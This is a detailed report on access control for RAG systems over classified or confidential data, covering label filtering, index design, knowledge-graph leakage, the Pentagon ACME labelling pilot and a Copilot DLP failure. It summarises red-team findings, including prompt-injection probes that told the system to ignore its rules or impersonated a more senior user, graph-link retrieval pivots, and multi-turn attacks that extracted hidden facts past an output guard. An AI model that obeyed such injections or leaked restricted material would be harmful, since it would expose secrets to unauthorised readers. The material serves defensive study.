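| Date | User's attributes then | Query | Returned | Withheld | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Reyes: Top Secret, ALPHA | Who supplies the factory? | D1 chunk 7, D2 chunk 3 | D3 chunk 2 | Names the supplier |
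| 6 May | Chen: Top Secret, ALPHA, BRAVO | Who supplies the factory? | D1 chunk 7, D3 chunk 2 | None | Names the supplier |
| 9 May | Reyes: Top Secret, ALPHA | When was the factory built? | D1 chunk 7, D4 chunk 1 | D3 chunk 2 | Gives only the date, from D4 |

The entry for 4 May is a spill, because the answer gave Reyes BRAVO information. Chen's entry is not a spill if Chen needed the information for work. On 9 May the chunk reached the model but did not affect the answer, so the investigator has to find out whether the screen also displayed the source passages. The investigator can then ask Reyes where the 4 May answer went, and search email and shared folders for its wording.

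Recording users' attributes at the time of the query prevents both false alarms and missed spills. If Chen left BRAVO on 1 June, a check against current records would make the 6 May answer look like a spill. If Reyes joined BRAVO on 10 June, the same check would miss the real spill. If the application had searched under its own account, the store's log would show that account three times, and the investigator would know that the chunk had left the store but not who had received it.

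Withheld chunks are hard to log if the store removes forbidden chunks before ranking the rest, because it never checks which of them would have matched. The store could run a second, unfiltered search just for the log, but that would take more computing and create another copy of sensitive results to protect. It could instead save the version of the index and the access rule in force, so that an investigator could rerun the query later. Either way, the log would help expose someone who keeps rephrasing a question to learn about D3, even if every attempt fails.

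The log needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive material in it, and the people who run the search system should not be able to edit it. Alerts should go straight to security officials outside the user's unit. Teixeira's supervisors wrote three memos about him, but the security officials received none of them.

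## Filtering search results by label: Apache Accumulo and a 2026 multitenant experiment

Once the document store has verified that a question comes from Reyes, it must compare Reyes's attributes with the label on every passage it might return. Apache Accumulo, an open-source database that originated at the US National Security Agency, makes this comparison for each value it stores. Its public documentation explains the labels but not how any agency uses them. The evidence on filtering RAG searches comes from university and company researchers working with public or synthetic data.

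### How Accumulo evaluates a label

Apache Accumulo's documentation page *Authorizations* defines a label as an expression made of codes that the database's owners choose. The symbol & means "and", | means "or", and an expression that mixes the two needs parentheses. A program that requests data supplies the codes the reader holds, and Accumulo leaves out of the results any value whose label those codes do not satisfy.

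Suppose Reyes holds the codes S, TS and ALPHA, and Chen holds S, TS, ALPHA and BRAVO:

- `TS&ALPHA`, the label on D2, requires both codes. Reyes and Chen both pass.
- `TS&BRAVO`, the label on D3, admits only Chen.
- `TS&(ALPHA|BRAVO)` requires TS and at least one of the two compartments. Chen passes, and so does Reyes, because ALPHA is enough.
- `TS&ALPHA&BRAVO` requires everything and admits only Chen.

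Under the read rule, a reader must hold every compartment on a document, so a report that draws on both ALPHA and BRAVO needs the last of these labels. If someone typed `|` (or) instead of `&` (and), every ALPHA reader could read the report. The `|` is correct when officials have decided that either group may read a document, or when a document may be released to a list of countries, as in `S&(USA|GBR)`.

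Accumulo's codes have no order, so a person who holds only TS cannot read a value labelled S, and the agency has to give every Top Secret reader the S code as well. The syntax also has no symbol for "not", so NOFORN has to be expressed as a positive requirement, such as a code that only US nationals hold. A program also cannot copy a marking like SECRET//SI directly into the label, because Accumulo accepts slashes only inside quotation marks and would treat the quoted string as one code instead of a level and a compartment.

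An agency could add a code for need-to-know. If D2's label were `TS&ALPHA&PROJECT7`, removing PROJECT7 from Chen's record would end Chen's access at the next query, and nobody would have to relabel any documents.

Accumulo returns an error if a program queries with codes that its account does not hold. For an application with many users, Accumulo's documentation recommends one account that holds all the codes any of them needs, with the application supplying each reader's codes at query time. This recreates the confused-deputy risk, because the error check would not stop the application from attaching Chen's codes to Reyes's question and getting D3 back. The documentation suggests getting the codes from a trusted third party, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

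### Labelling chunks

In a RAG system, each chunk has a label. A chunk that spans two paragraphs needs both of their labels, joined by "and" (`&` in Accumulo's notation). If one paragraph is labelled `S` and the next `TS&BRAVO`, the chunk's label is `(S)&(TS&BRAVO)`. The parentheses are unnecessary here, but a program should always add them in case one of the labels contains an "or".

Many systems overlap their chunks so that a sentence near a boundary keeps some context, but this makes straddling more common. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) used chunks of 300 tokens (words or parts of words) with an overlap of 50. With those settings, the last 50 tokens of a BRAVO paragraph could reappear at the start of a chunk that is otherwise only Secret. It is safer to cut the document wherever the paragraph markings change and then split any long stretches, with no overlap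 across a change of marking.

That produces some very short chunks, which may hurt the answers. Chen and Taipalus (2026), in *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering*, built a medical system in which each of 16,412 question-and-answer pairs was one chunk with one category, and each user's role determined which categories they could access. In early trials, sentence-length chunks made the answers less correct, while chunks of several pairs brought in irrelevant material. Their data came in units that suited both search and access control, whereas an intelligence report that alternates between Secret and BRAVO paragraphs does not.

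Labels can also change after indexing. Ingber and Liberty (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient Metadata Filtering in Pinecone's Serverless Vector Database*, describe this as a design problem for their company's product, because the data used for filtering may change separately from the search index. If an agency adds BRAVO to D1, it has to update the label on every chunk of D1 but can keep the embeddings, since the text has not changed.

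Deletion is harder, because some indexes mark an embedding as deleted without erasing it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, describes an experiment on such indexes by Chakraborttii and colleagues. The embedding remained until someone rebuilt the index, and an attacker with access to the index could recover some of the original text. After a spill, an agency would therefore have to rebuild the index as well as delete the chunk.

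The cache should record the source chunks of each saved answer as well as its combined label. Otherwise, when D1 moves into BRAVO, an answer saved the week before will keep its old label, and Reyes will still be able to read it.

### Filtering before, during or after the search

Suppose Reyes asks a question that D3 matches best, followed by D2 and then D1. Suppose also that each document is one chunk and that the system is set to put two chunks in the prompt.

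If the system filters after searching, the search returns D3 and D2, the filter removes D3, and the model receives only D2. If the system filters first, it searches only D1, D2 and D4, and the model receives D2 and D1. Reyes does not get D3 either way, but filtering afterwards also leaves out D1, which may contain the answer. If the screen usually lists two sources and this time lists one, Reyes can also guess that the system withheld something, which would matter if D3 were exempt from discovery.

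The usual remedy is to fetch extra results and then filter them, but it is difficult to choose how many to fetch, according to *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026). The reader gets too few results if the number is too low, and the search slows down if it is too high. Milvus, a widely used vector database, starts with the number wanted and doubles it until enough results pass the filter. For Reyes, it would fetch two chunks, of which one passes, and then four, of which three pass. The final result is the same as with filtering first, but it takes two searches. Someone who timed the responses might be able to tell when forbidden chunks ranked highly.

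A reader could collect such hints over many questions. Little research on defences covers attacks on that scale. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack papers looked beyond a single known question or record, compared with only 2 of 56 defence papers.

The system can also apply the filter during the search, so forbidden chunks never enter the results. Chen and Taipalus did this with Qdrant, another vector database. Their system looked up the user's role, built a filter from the permitted categories and sent it to Qdrant along with the question's embedding. If the question asked for a forbidden category, the system searched the permitted ones and could warn the user that some information was restricted. Such a warning would suit a discoverable file but not an exempt one.

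All of these methods keep forbidden text away from the model. Checking the model's answer instead gives much weaker protection. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that stopped a model from copying eight-word sequences out of private documents. The guard eliminated long copied passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts. Other researchers have tried building access rules into the embeddings, which has its own security problems.

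### Why restrictive filters are slow or miss results

In a small store, the system can compare the question with every permitted chunk. Large stores usually rely on approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only part of the index and so sometimes misses a close match. The standard measure of its quality is recall, the share of the true closest matches that the search finds.

A common index for this purpose is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a network that links each embedding to similar ones. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, explain how a search works. It starts in a sparse upper layer with long-distance links, moves step by step towards the question's embedding, and drops into denser layers. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates it has found, typically 50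 to 200 for a request for ten results.

Forbidden chunks take up places in that list. To compensate, the list has to grow by roughly this factor:

**λ = all chunks in the index ÷ chunks the reader may read**

If an index holds a million chunks and Reyes may read 50,000 of them, λ is 20, so a list of 100 candidates has to grow to 2,000. Han and colleagues found that search time rises almost in proportion to the length of the list. The formula also relies on the average share of readable chunks across the whole index. If Reyes asks about a factory covered mostly in BRAVO material, forbidden chunks will be concentrated among the closest matches, and even 2,000 candidates may be too few.

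Filtering during the search creates a different problem, because a search that cannot pass through forbidden chunks may lose its route to permitted ones. ACORN, a modified form of HNSW, keeps more routes open by giving each chunk a longer list of neighbours. *RACORN* (2026) compared such methods on five datasets while reducing the share of items that passed the filter from 3 percent to 0.1 percent. A version of ACORN lost recall as the filter tightened. Ordinary HNSW kept its recall, but its search time doubled whenever the permitted share halved. The new method, RACORN-1, could reach a recall above 0.95 in every case.

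At 0.1 percent, though, the fastest method on all five datasets was to skip the index and compare the question with every permitted item. It was 6 to 238 times faster than RACORN-1 at a recall of 0.9. In a store of a million chunks, this takes only 1,000 comparisons, and the search cannot miss a permitted match. But this speed depends on the system already having the list of permitted items. Testing a million labels to build the list for each question would lose much of the advantage, so an agency would have to prepare lists in advance and update them whenever labels or access rights changed.

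Filtering after the search is competitive when most items pass the filter. In *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026), a database extension that filters after searching was about as fast as a library that filters first, and sometimes slightly faster. In *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), methods that filter afterwards slowed down more sharply than others when few items passed. Newer indexes have improved on both approaches, but restrictive filters remain a problem. The index in *Dynamic Graph Indexing for Label-Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) generally beat its competitors, except on one dataset under very restrictive filters.

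A compartment with few members greatly restricts what everyone else can search only if it holds most of the store. More often, a filter is very restrictive because the reader has little access, as with a new analyst or a foreign liaison officer. The system could therefore choose a search method for each reader, scanning a short list of permitted chunks when the liaison officer searches and using the full index for someone allowed to read nearly everything.

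### One shared index or several

An agency can avoid much of this by building separate indexes. If an index contains only chunks that Reyes may read, λ is 1 and the search doesn't need a larger list. However, a chunk that many readers share has to be copied into many indexes.

Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HONEYBEE*, measured that cost with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles, such as "manager", each of which carried permission to read certain documents. They generated permissions in several patterns and compared the storage needed with that of a single shared index:

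| Permission pattern | Average share of the store a user can read | One index per role | One index per combination of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5 times | 3.5 times |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8 times | 74.9 times |
| Layered, up to three roles per user | 12.8% | 7.0 times | 134 times |
| Layered, up to nine roles per user | 28.5% | 7.0 times | 408 times |

Indexes for every combination of roles used more storage than indexes for single roles but were only slightly faster. Zhong and colleagues' system, HoneyBee, duplicates only the chunks for which duplication saves the most time. It answered queries up to 13.5 times faster than a shared index whose results were filtered afterwards, while using 1.24 times the memory.

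That figure comes from searches for 100 results. For ten results, an earlier version of the study reported a sixfold gain with 1.4 times the storage. A language model often needs only one to five passages, so the sixfold gain is probably closer to what a simple RAG system would get, although a system that reranks a long list of candidates might benefit more. HoneyBee helped much less when permissions were random or when users could read a large part of the store.

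Han and colleagues' system, VEDA, first sorts chunks into blocks so that everyone who may read one chunk in a block may read all of them. It then copies or merges blocks within a storage limit, builds HNSW indexes for the large ones and scans the small ones directly. In tests on three datasets, with one role per query, VEDA was 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee. For readers with access to most of the data, a shared index was still more efficient.

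In these studies, a user with two roles may read whatever either role permits, but a document marked with both the ALPHA and BRAVO compartments is open only to people who hold both. Such a document therefore needs its own index, separate from the ALPHA and BRAVO indexes.

This suggests dividing the store by label instead of by reader. The four example documents would need three indexes: one for Secret (D1 and D4), one for Top Secret ALPHA (D2) and one for Top Secret BRAVO (D3). The system would search two indexes for Reyes's question and all three for Chen's, then merge the results by similarity. Each chunk would be stored once, avoiding the duplication that the contractor Ron Wilcom objected to in separate stores. The drawback is that a question could require many searches. Three levels and ten compartments allow 3,072 labels, although a real store would use far fewer.

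Separate indexes also protect D3 if the chunk filter fails, because Reyes's search never opens the BRAVO index. HoneyBee and VEDA give up part of this protection because both may place chunks with different permissions in one index to save space and then rely on a filter.

### The "Securing the Agent" experiment

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat AI tested filtering in a complete RAG system in May 2026. They used OGX, an open-source framework formerly named Llama Stack. The "tenants" are departments or customers that share the software but must not see each other's documents.

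When a document enters OGX, the system attaches the tenant's attributes to every chunk. When a user asks a question, OGX checks whether the user may open the collection and then filters individual chunks. Only permitted chunks go into the prompt, so the tenants can share one model. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may reveal anything it receives, so they give it no part in enforcing the rules.

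An AI agent may alternate between calling the model and using a search tool several times before it answers. This loop can run in the user's own application (the client) or on the server. The researchers also tried both arrangements, each with the filter on and off.

The test store held 300 synthetic documents, 100 each for finance, engineering and legal tenants. For each arrangement, the researchers ran 300 ordinary questions and 300 probes in which a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. Without the filter, 98 to 100 percent of the probes returned at least one forbidden chunk, while none did with the filter on.

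The unfiltered figure is high partly because the probes were requests for forbidden documents. It does not measure how often employees would receive forbidden text while asking about their own work.

Another 90 probes added instructions meant to defeat the controls, for example by telling the system to ignore its rules or by impersonating someone with more authority. The table gives the results along with the speed measurements:

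| Loop runs on | Filter | Injection probes that leaked | Median response time | Queries per second with 25 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Off | 72 of 90 | 3.6 seconds | 5.4 |
| Client | On | 0 of 90 | 3.4 seconds | 4.2 |
| Server | Off | 56 of 90 | 7.5 seconds | 2.2 |
| Server | On | 0 of 90 | 6.4 seconds | 2.6 |

These instructions did not bypass the filter because it took the user's identity from the sign-in system and did not use the text of the question to decide access. The researchers put the instructions in the user's own questions, not in stored files, so the experiment did not test indirect prompt injection.

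Filtering added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the sign-in server took about 14 of them, finding the right collection about 5, and evaluating the access rule less than 1. The outside company's model took a varying time to reply, which is why the table shows filtered responses as slightly faster. Arceo and Narsing conclude that filtering does not reduce the number of queries the system can handle, but in their figures the rate fell from 5.4 to 4.2 queries per second on the client and rose on the server.

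Running the loop on the server added about three seconds per question and roughly halved the number of queries the system could handle. With the filter on, it did not reduce leakage compared with running the loop on the client, but it prevents users from tampering with the loop. A modified client could skip the filtered search and call an unfiltered one, if the server offered one.

The most useful result for a large archive concerns the timing of the filter. The test database, sqlite-vec, filtered after searching, and the researchers had it fetch five times as many chunks as they wanted. They measured how many of the five best permitted chunks it found:

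| Chunks in the store | Recall |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Recall fell in exact proportion to the size of the store. At 50,000 chunks the system leaked nothing but missed almost all the relevant chunks, and an analyst could easily have taken the empty result to mean that no relevant documents existed. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search and report that these keep a recall of 1.000 at every store size. The *RACORN* measurements suggest that this is optimistic for approximate indexes when very few chunks pass the filter.

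Several of the experiment's assumptions fit a company better than an intelligence agency. Each document had one owner, so the test included no files with two compartments and no readers with overlapping access. The design assumes that ownership data never changes after a document enters the system, but officials do change classification labels. It also excludes insiders with access to the infrastructure, such as Jack Teixeira, and attacks that measure response times.

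### When a permitted passage links to a forbidden one

Some RAG systems follow links between documents as well as searching by similarity. They build a knowledge graph that connects each chunk to the people, companies and places it mentions. This helps answer questions that draw on several documents, but following the links can bypass the label filter.

Suppose D2 and D3 both mention a company, Marlow Freight:

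1. Reyes asks about shipments, and the filtered search correctly returns D2 and not D3.
2. The system looks up D2 in the graph and finds its link to Marlow Freight.
3. It follows the links from Marlow Freight to other chunks that mention the company, including one from D3.
4. It adds the D3 chunk to the prompt.

The filter worked in step 1, but nothing repeated the check in step 3. Thornton measured how often this happens in three collections, using a simulated user with limited access in each. The first was a synthetic company archive with four tenants and four levels of sensitivity. The second was 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, divided by department. The third was annual reports from 20 companies, divided by industry.

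| Collection | Ordinary filtered search: queries that leaked | With graph links: queries that leaked | Forbidden items per query, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic archive | 0% | 95% | 16.0 |
| Enron emails | 0% | 70% | 7.1 |
| Annual reports | 0% | 9% | 0.4 |

For the synthetic archive, these figures cover 350 ordinary questions, with no attack. Every leak in all three collections went from a permitted chunk to a shared name, and from there to a forbidden chunk. Leaks were more common where the groups shared more names. Many compartments in an intelligence archive may cover the same people and places, so such an archive could be closer to the synthetic archive than to the annual reports. This is a guess, since nobody has published such a test on classified files.

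When Thornton rebuilt the synthetic archive without the shared vendors, staff and projects he had deliberately included, 93 percent of queries still leaked. The name-extraction software had also picked out dates, sums of money and general terms, which linked the tenants too. A better embedding model made the leakage slightly worse, because the starting chunks it found were more relevant and contained more names.

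The remedy is to check the user's access again at every step through the graph. In Thornton's tests, this reduced leaks to zero in all three collections and added less than a millisecond. In the synthetic archive, this also cut the prompt from about 110 items to between 50 and 56, still far more than the 10 from an ordinary search.

The program he tested, however, followed all the links first and then removed every item that failed the check. This removed all the shared names, because a name like Marlow Freight belonged to no tenant and so matched none. A program that stopped at each failed check would stop at Marlow Freight and never reach D1 by that route, even if D1 mentioned the company and Reyes was allowed to read it. The 50 to 56 items are therefore what remains when filtering happens after the links are followed, and a check at every step might preserve much less.

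Thornton proposed but did not test a more precise design, which would store with each name a list of the tenants whose documents mention it. Reyes's search could pass through Marlow Freight because a document open to Reyes mentions the company. The system would then check each chunk reached through that name.

For classified material, the links between names need labels too. In this study, the system gave the model each name with up to three of its links, and the leak counts excluded names that belonged to no tenant. If the software extracted from D3 that Marlow Freight supplies a certain factory, that link is BRAVO information even when no text from D3 reaches the prompt. The link should be labeled `TS&BRAVO`, and so should the company's name if D3 is the only document that mentions it.

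## Who writes the labels: the Pentagon's ACME pilot and the cost of labelling errors

Liu and colleagues found in their survey that claims of zero leakage from a RAG defence usually depend on assumptions such as perfectly clean permission data. In an agency, people write the labels, and a filter applies them even when they are wrong. If someone leaves BRAVO off D3, the database will return D3 to Reyes and the log will show an ordinary permitted search.

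In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a trial of AI tools for this work. The public information about the trial comes from government documents that journalists have described. The measurements of how well models classify text or enforce access rules come from laboratory tests that used declassified papers, a synthetic company archive and a fantasy game.

### How a document gets its label

An original classification authority is an official with the power to decide, for the first time, that a piece of information needs protection. The decision normally goes into a classification guide, which contains instructions for marking that information. An analyst who later writes about the information uses the guide to mark the paragraph, and the RAG software turns the marking into a label on a chunk.

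If an official decides that the name of a factory's supplier belongs in BRAVO, D3's label could still be wrong because the guide is out of date, the analyst overlooked the entry or the software misread the marking. The filter uses only the final label, whether or not it is correct.

Guides go out of date because threats change, information leaks and new reasons for disclosure arise, according to the Federation of American Scientists article *Secrecy System to Undergo “Thoughtful Scrutiny”*. Agencies carried out a second general review of guidance five years after the first. The first review seems to have helped reduce the number of new secrets, which reached a record low in 2014.

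### The ACME pilot

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed the memo on 5 October 2026, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The memo orders a small-scale deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. The pilot is to start within six months, and the Secretary of the Air Force will run it for the whole department. If it succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions.

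That phrase doesn't specify how much the AI will decide. A reference could be just a searchable, current record of officials' decisions, which would help with outdated guides and carry little risk. But the memo also calls ACME an automated classification capability, which suggests that it will at least propose labels. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models the pilot would use.

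Feinberg blamed existing procedures for incorrect classifications that trap data in separate systems and slow its release to the public. According to an August notice to industry, hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions, and they use old software that results in outdated documentation, high error rates and frequent over-classification. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper. Reading it once, at one minute a page, would take about 2.3 million hours, or a year's work for more than 1,100 people.

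In 2018 the Pentagon was already looking for software to help choose a document's classification level and who can read it, and to redact passages automatically for people cleared to see only part of it, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018).

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that the memo was right about over-classification and that automation could correct human mistakes in both directions. He thought most of the information was not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he worried that AI could also misclassify information faster, and that an adversary might then get it from an ally with weaker security. Faster declassification could also release harmless-looking facts that together reveal a secret. He questioned whether the pilot was too short.

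Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on 24 November that the department was introducing ACME to help manage its growing volume of classified material. If the first users already have it, the pilot started more than four months before the deadline. No error rate for ACME appears to be public.

### Too low or too high

Under-labelling means giving text a label that admits people who should not read it, and over-labelling means giving it one that keeps out people who should. One mistake can do both. If D3 carries `TS&ALPHA` instead of `TS&BRAVO`, Reyes can read it and a colleague who holds only BRAVO cannot.

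Over-labelling is harder to notice than under-labelling. Someone who receives an under-labelled passage may recognise it as sensitive and report it. An over-labelled passage reaches only people with more access than it should require, who have little reason to complain, and the analyst who needed it never learns that it is missing.

When several documents repeat a fact, over-labelling is less likely to hide it and under-labelling is more likely to expose it. Suppose the supplier's name appears in three documents whose labelling errors are independent. If each document has a 10 percent chance of being over-labelled, a reader entitled to the name loses access to all three copies only 0.1 percent of the time. If each has a 1 percent chance of being under-labelled, a reader who should not see the name can find at least one copy about 3 percent of the time.

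### How often a bad label reaches an answer

Let p be the share of chunks that pass the filter for a given reader but should not have. If errors are independent and the system puts k chunks in the prompt, the chance that at least one of them is forbidden is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

With p at 1 percent and ten chunks, this is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent. Nearly one answer in ten would draw on a prompt containing something the reader should not have. Longer prompts make it worse:

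| Share of passing chunks that are forbidden | 5 chunks | 10 chunks | 50 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 92.3% |

These figures count forbidden chunks in the prompt, and the model will not use every one of them in its answer.

The share p can be much higher than the error rate of the labels. Suppose Reyes may read 50,000 of the million chunks in a store, and 1 percent of the other 950,000 have labels that wrongly admit Reyes. Those 9,500 chunks bring the total that pass the filter to 59,500, so p is 16 percent. An answer built on ten chunks would then include at least one forbidden chunk 82 percent of the time.

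If Chen may instead read 950,000 chunks, and 1 percent of the remaining 50,000 wrongly admit Chen, only 500 forbidden chunks pass. The chance that a ten-chunk answer includes at least one of them is about 0.5 percent. The labelling error rate is the same in both cases, but readers with the least access are the most exposed to its effects. An agency that tested its system with senior staff would therefore see almost no problem.

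Real errors are unlikely to be independent. An analyst who misreads a guide may mark a whole report wrongly, and an outdated guide can cause errors in every report on a programme. Suppose p is 1 percent, errors affect whole documents, and all ten chunks in each prompt come from one document. Then 1 percent of answers are affected, but each contains ten forbidden chunks. The average is the same as before, 0.1 forbidden chunks per answer.

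Clustering by subject is more dangerous because the search looks for chunks on the same subject as the question. If half the passing chunks about the factory should be in BRAVO, a ten-chunk answer about the factory will almost certainly contain at least one of them, while answers on other subjects may contain none. Reyes's security officer would learn very little from an overall average. Sampling labels within each subject and for each group of readers would be more useful.

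### ARBITER: a language model instead of a label check

A model could also judge each question and answer directly, without relying on an exact match between labels and permissions. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, built such a system at the University of Turin and the technology company Reply Spike. An administrator describes each role in ordinary language, and the system then takes five steps:

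1. A model reads the question, works out which roles might reasonably ask it and refuses it if the user's role is not among them.
2. The system adds the role to the question before searching, which steers the results towards suitable documents.
3. The model writes an answer.
4. A separate model checks the answer against the retrieved text.
5. The first model reads the answer and blocks it if the role should not see it.

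The researchers tested this on 603 spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, each tagged with the types of character that can cast it. A wizard may ask about a fireball but not about a healing spell reserved for clerics and paladins. The system was supposed to block 261 of the 389 questions and allow the other 128. For comparison, the researchers also used a simple static filter that matched the user's role against the spell's tags and passed permitted documents to the same model.

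With the best of four models, ARBITER made the right decision 85 percent of the time, against 91 percent for the static filter. The gap looks modest, but the published precision and recall make it possible to work out roughly how many mistakes of each kind the systems made:

| Model | ARBITER: let through, of 261 | ARBITER: wrongly refused, of 128 | Static filter: let through, of 261 | Static filter: wrongly refused, of 128 |
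|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23 | 35 | 5 | 32 |
| Phi4-14B | 31 | 37 | 18 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 26 | 59 | 3 | 39 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 18 | 81 | 5 | 25 |

With Qwen2.5-14B, the two systems refused about the same number of legitimate questions, but ARBITER let through more than four times as many forbidden ones. For classified material, this difference matters far more than the six-point gap in accuracy.

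The static filter's own mistakes had little to do with labels. Sometimes the search missed the relevant spell because its similarity score fell below a cut-off. At other times the model answered from what it had learned about the game in training. A model never trained on BRAVO material could not make the second kind of mistake about D3, so the static filter would probably do better in an intelligence archive than it did here.

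However, the tags gave the static filter correct labels, so the experiment could not show which approach does better when labels are wrong or missing, which is when a model's judgement would be most useful. The models were also small, including versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters, because the researchers wanted to run them locally. Current large models would probably make fewer mistakes. Lorenzo and colleagues warn that the remaining gap may be unacceptable for classified documents.

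Learned filters also depend on how people phrase their questions. Liu and colleagues cite Byun and colleagues' company confidentiality filter, whose recall fell to 74 percent when users did not name the project they were asking about. An analyst might leave out a programme's name without meaning to evade the filter, for example by writing "the March delivery" instead.

ACME could avoid this weakness if the model proposes a label once, an official approves it and an ordinary filter enforces it. The official can inspect and correct a stored label. ARBITER makes a new judgement for each question, so nobody can approve it beforehand.

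### Corrupting labels on purpose

Thornton tested how wrong labels affected his knowledge-graph system, which checked the reader's access at every step. He reports no measured leakage with up to 5 percent of labels wrong. Citing this result, Liu and colleagues write that such defences "remain vulnerable" when 5 to 10 percent of labels are randomly corrupted. Both accounts could be right if leaks began just above 5 percent.

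Even so, zero leaks is a surprisingly good result. The system put dozens of items in each prompt, and a random error should sometimes give another tenant's chunk a label that lets the reader see it. Perhaps most of the errors blocked access to text instead of exposing it. The test would also miss leaks if it counted them using the corrupted labels, because a wrongly admitted chunk would look permitted. A 5 percent error rate is not a safe target for an agency until someone repeats the test with errors that cluster by document and subject.

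Thornton adds that the check withstands forged labels only if the system assigns labels itself instead of accepting them from whoever uploads a file. D4 came from outside the agency, so the marking at the top of its first page is only its author's claim. Having a model read D4 and choose its label does not entirely solve this, because the author could write text intended to sway the model.

### Machine labels against human ones

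Gelbard and Hamilton (2025), at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, trained models to predict the classification level of declassified government documents, with funding from an Air Force AI programme. Because the documents were real, this is the closest public evidence on ACME's task. Many came from imperfect scans, as would much of the 140-million-page backlog. The researchers also had to deal with classification markings left in the text, because a model could score well just by finding the word SECRET.

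DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than today's chatbots, identified more than 70 percent of the Top Secret documents. Its macro F1 score, which accounts for both missed documents and false alarms and weights each classification level equally, was 0.75 out of 1. Older methods had similar overall accuracy but missed more of the Top Secret documents, which were rare in the collection.

Since there is no level above Top Secret, every Top Secret document the model missed got a label that was too low. With a miss rate of nearly 30 percent, the model would need human review. The level is also the easier part of a marking to get right. A model for Reyes's agency would have to recognise BRAVO material too, and a small compartment provides few examples to learn from.

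There is little evidence on how the models' error rates compare with people's. The August notice says that current methods have high error rates but gives no figure. Gelbard and Hamilton scored their models against labels that people had assigned, and they warn that those labels are uncertain, so when a model disagreed with an official, the official may have been wrong.

An agency could measure this before relying on ACME. Several trained officials would label the same sample of documents without seeing each other's labels or the model's. Their disagreements would show how consistently people label. A senior panel could then settle the disputed cases, and the agency could count how often the officials and the model had each labelled too low or too high.

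Without such figures, the case for machine labelling rests mainly on scale and consistency. Gelbard and Hamilton put the manual work at millions of hours a year across the government. A model can quickly apply a revised guide to the whole archive, which people could never do. But if it misapplies the guide, it will probably repeat the mistake throughout the archive, whereas hundreds of officials would make more varied mistakes. The model's errors would be easier to correct, though, once someone found the pattern.

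Human review is the usual safeguard. In a presentation on declassification tools published by the Public Interest Declassification Board, or PIDB (2024), the security research laboratory ARLIS said that technology "will never supplant humans, but could augment them". Relying on human judgement is sensible for a difficult report, but reviewers cannot carefully read 140 million pages. A workable compromise would be to send them the passages the model is unsure about, along with a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes the model made with confidence.

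Somebody also has to decide how cautious the model should be. Let r be the model's estimate of the probability that a passage belongs in BRAVO, U the cost of exposing a BRAVO passage, and O the cost of needlessly withholding an ordinary one. Adding the BRAVO label has the lower expected cost when:

**r > O / (U + O)**

If exposure is 99 times as harmful as withholding, the model should add BRAVO whenever r is above 1 percent. It would then restrict a passage even if it estimated a 98 percent chance that the passage was ordinary. Officials who fear blame for a leak more than blame for excessive secrecy already work in much the same way, and a model set up to weight errors as they do would reproduce the over-classification that Feinberg wants ACME to fix.

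## Microsoft 365 Copilot: confidential emails summarised despite their labels

A correct label protects a document only if the software acts on it. For several weeks in early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential at organisations whose policies excluded those emails from its answers. Copilot Chat is a RAG system in everyday office use, since it searches an organisation's emails and files and answers questions from what it finds. The evidence on the incident comes from Microsoft's notices and documentation, trade reporting and consultants' tests, and none of it comes from a classified network.

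### Incident CW1226324

Microsoft's customers can write data loss prevention (DLP) policies, which block certain uses of sensitive content. One kind of DLP rule stops Copilot from processing any item with a chosen label. Microsoft said in a notice that it would extend this rule to emails between June and September 2025, so the email control was less than eight months old when it failed.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service advisory, numbered CW1226324. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* adds details from a log of Microsoft's alerts:

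| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Earliest date that Microsoft gives for the problem |
| 3 February | Microsoft logs the problem, finds the cause and starts deploying a fix within three hours |
| 10 February | Microsoft reports that the fix is still rolling out |
| 18 February | BleepingComputer's report brings the problem to wide attention, and Microsoft begins contacting some affected users |
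| 19 February | The fix is still spreading to the remaining servers |

Office365ITPros dates the first customer reports to 21 January. The Stack said it was unclear whether that was the date of those reports or of a software update that broke the control. If customers were already reporting the flaw that day, it probably began earlier.

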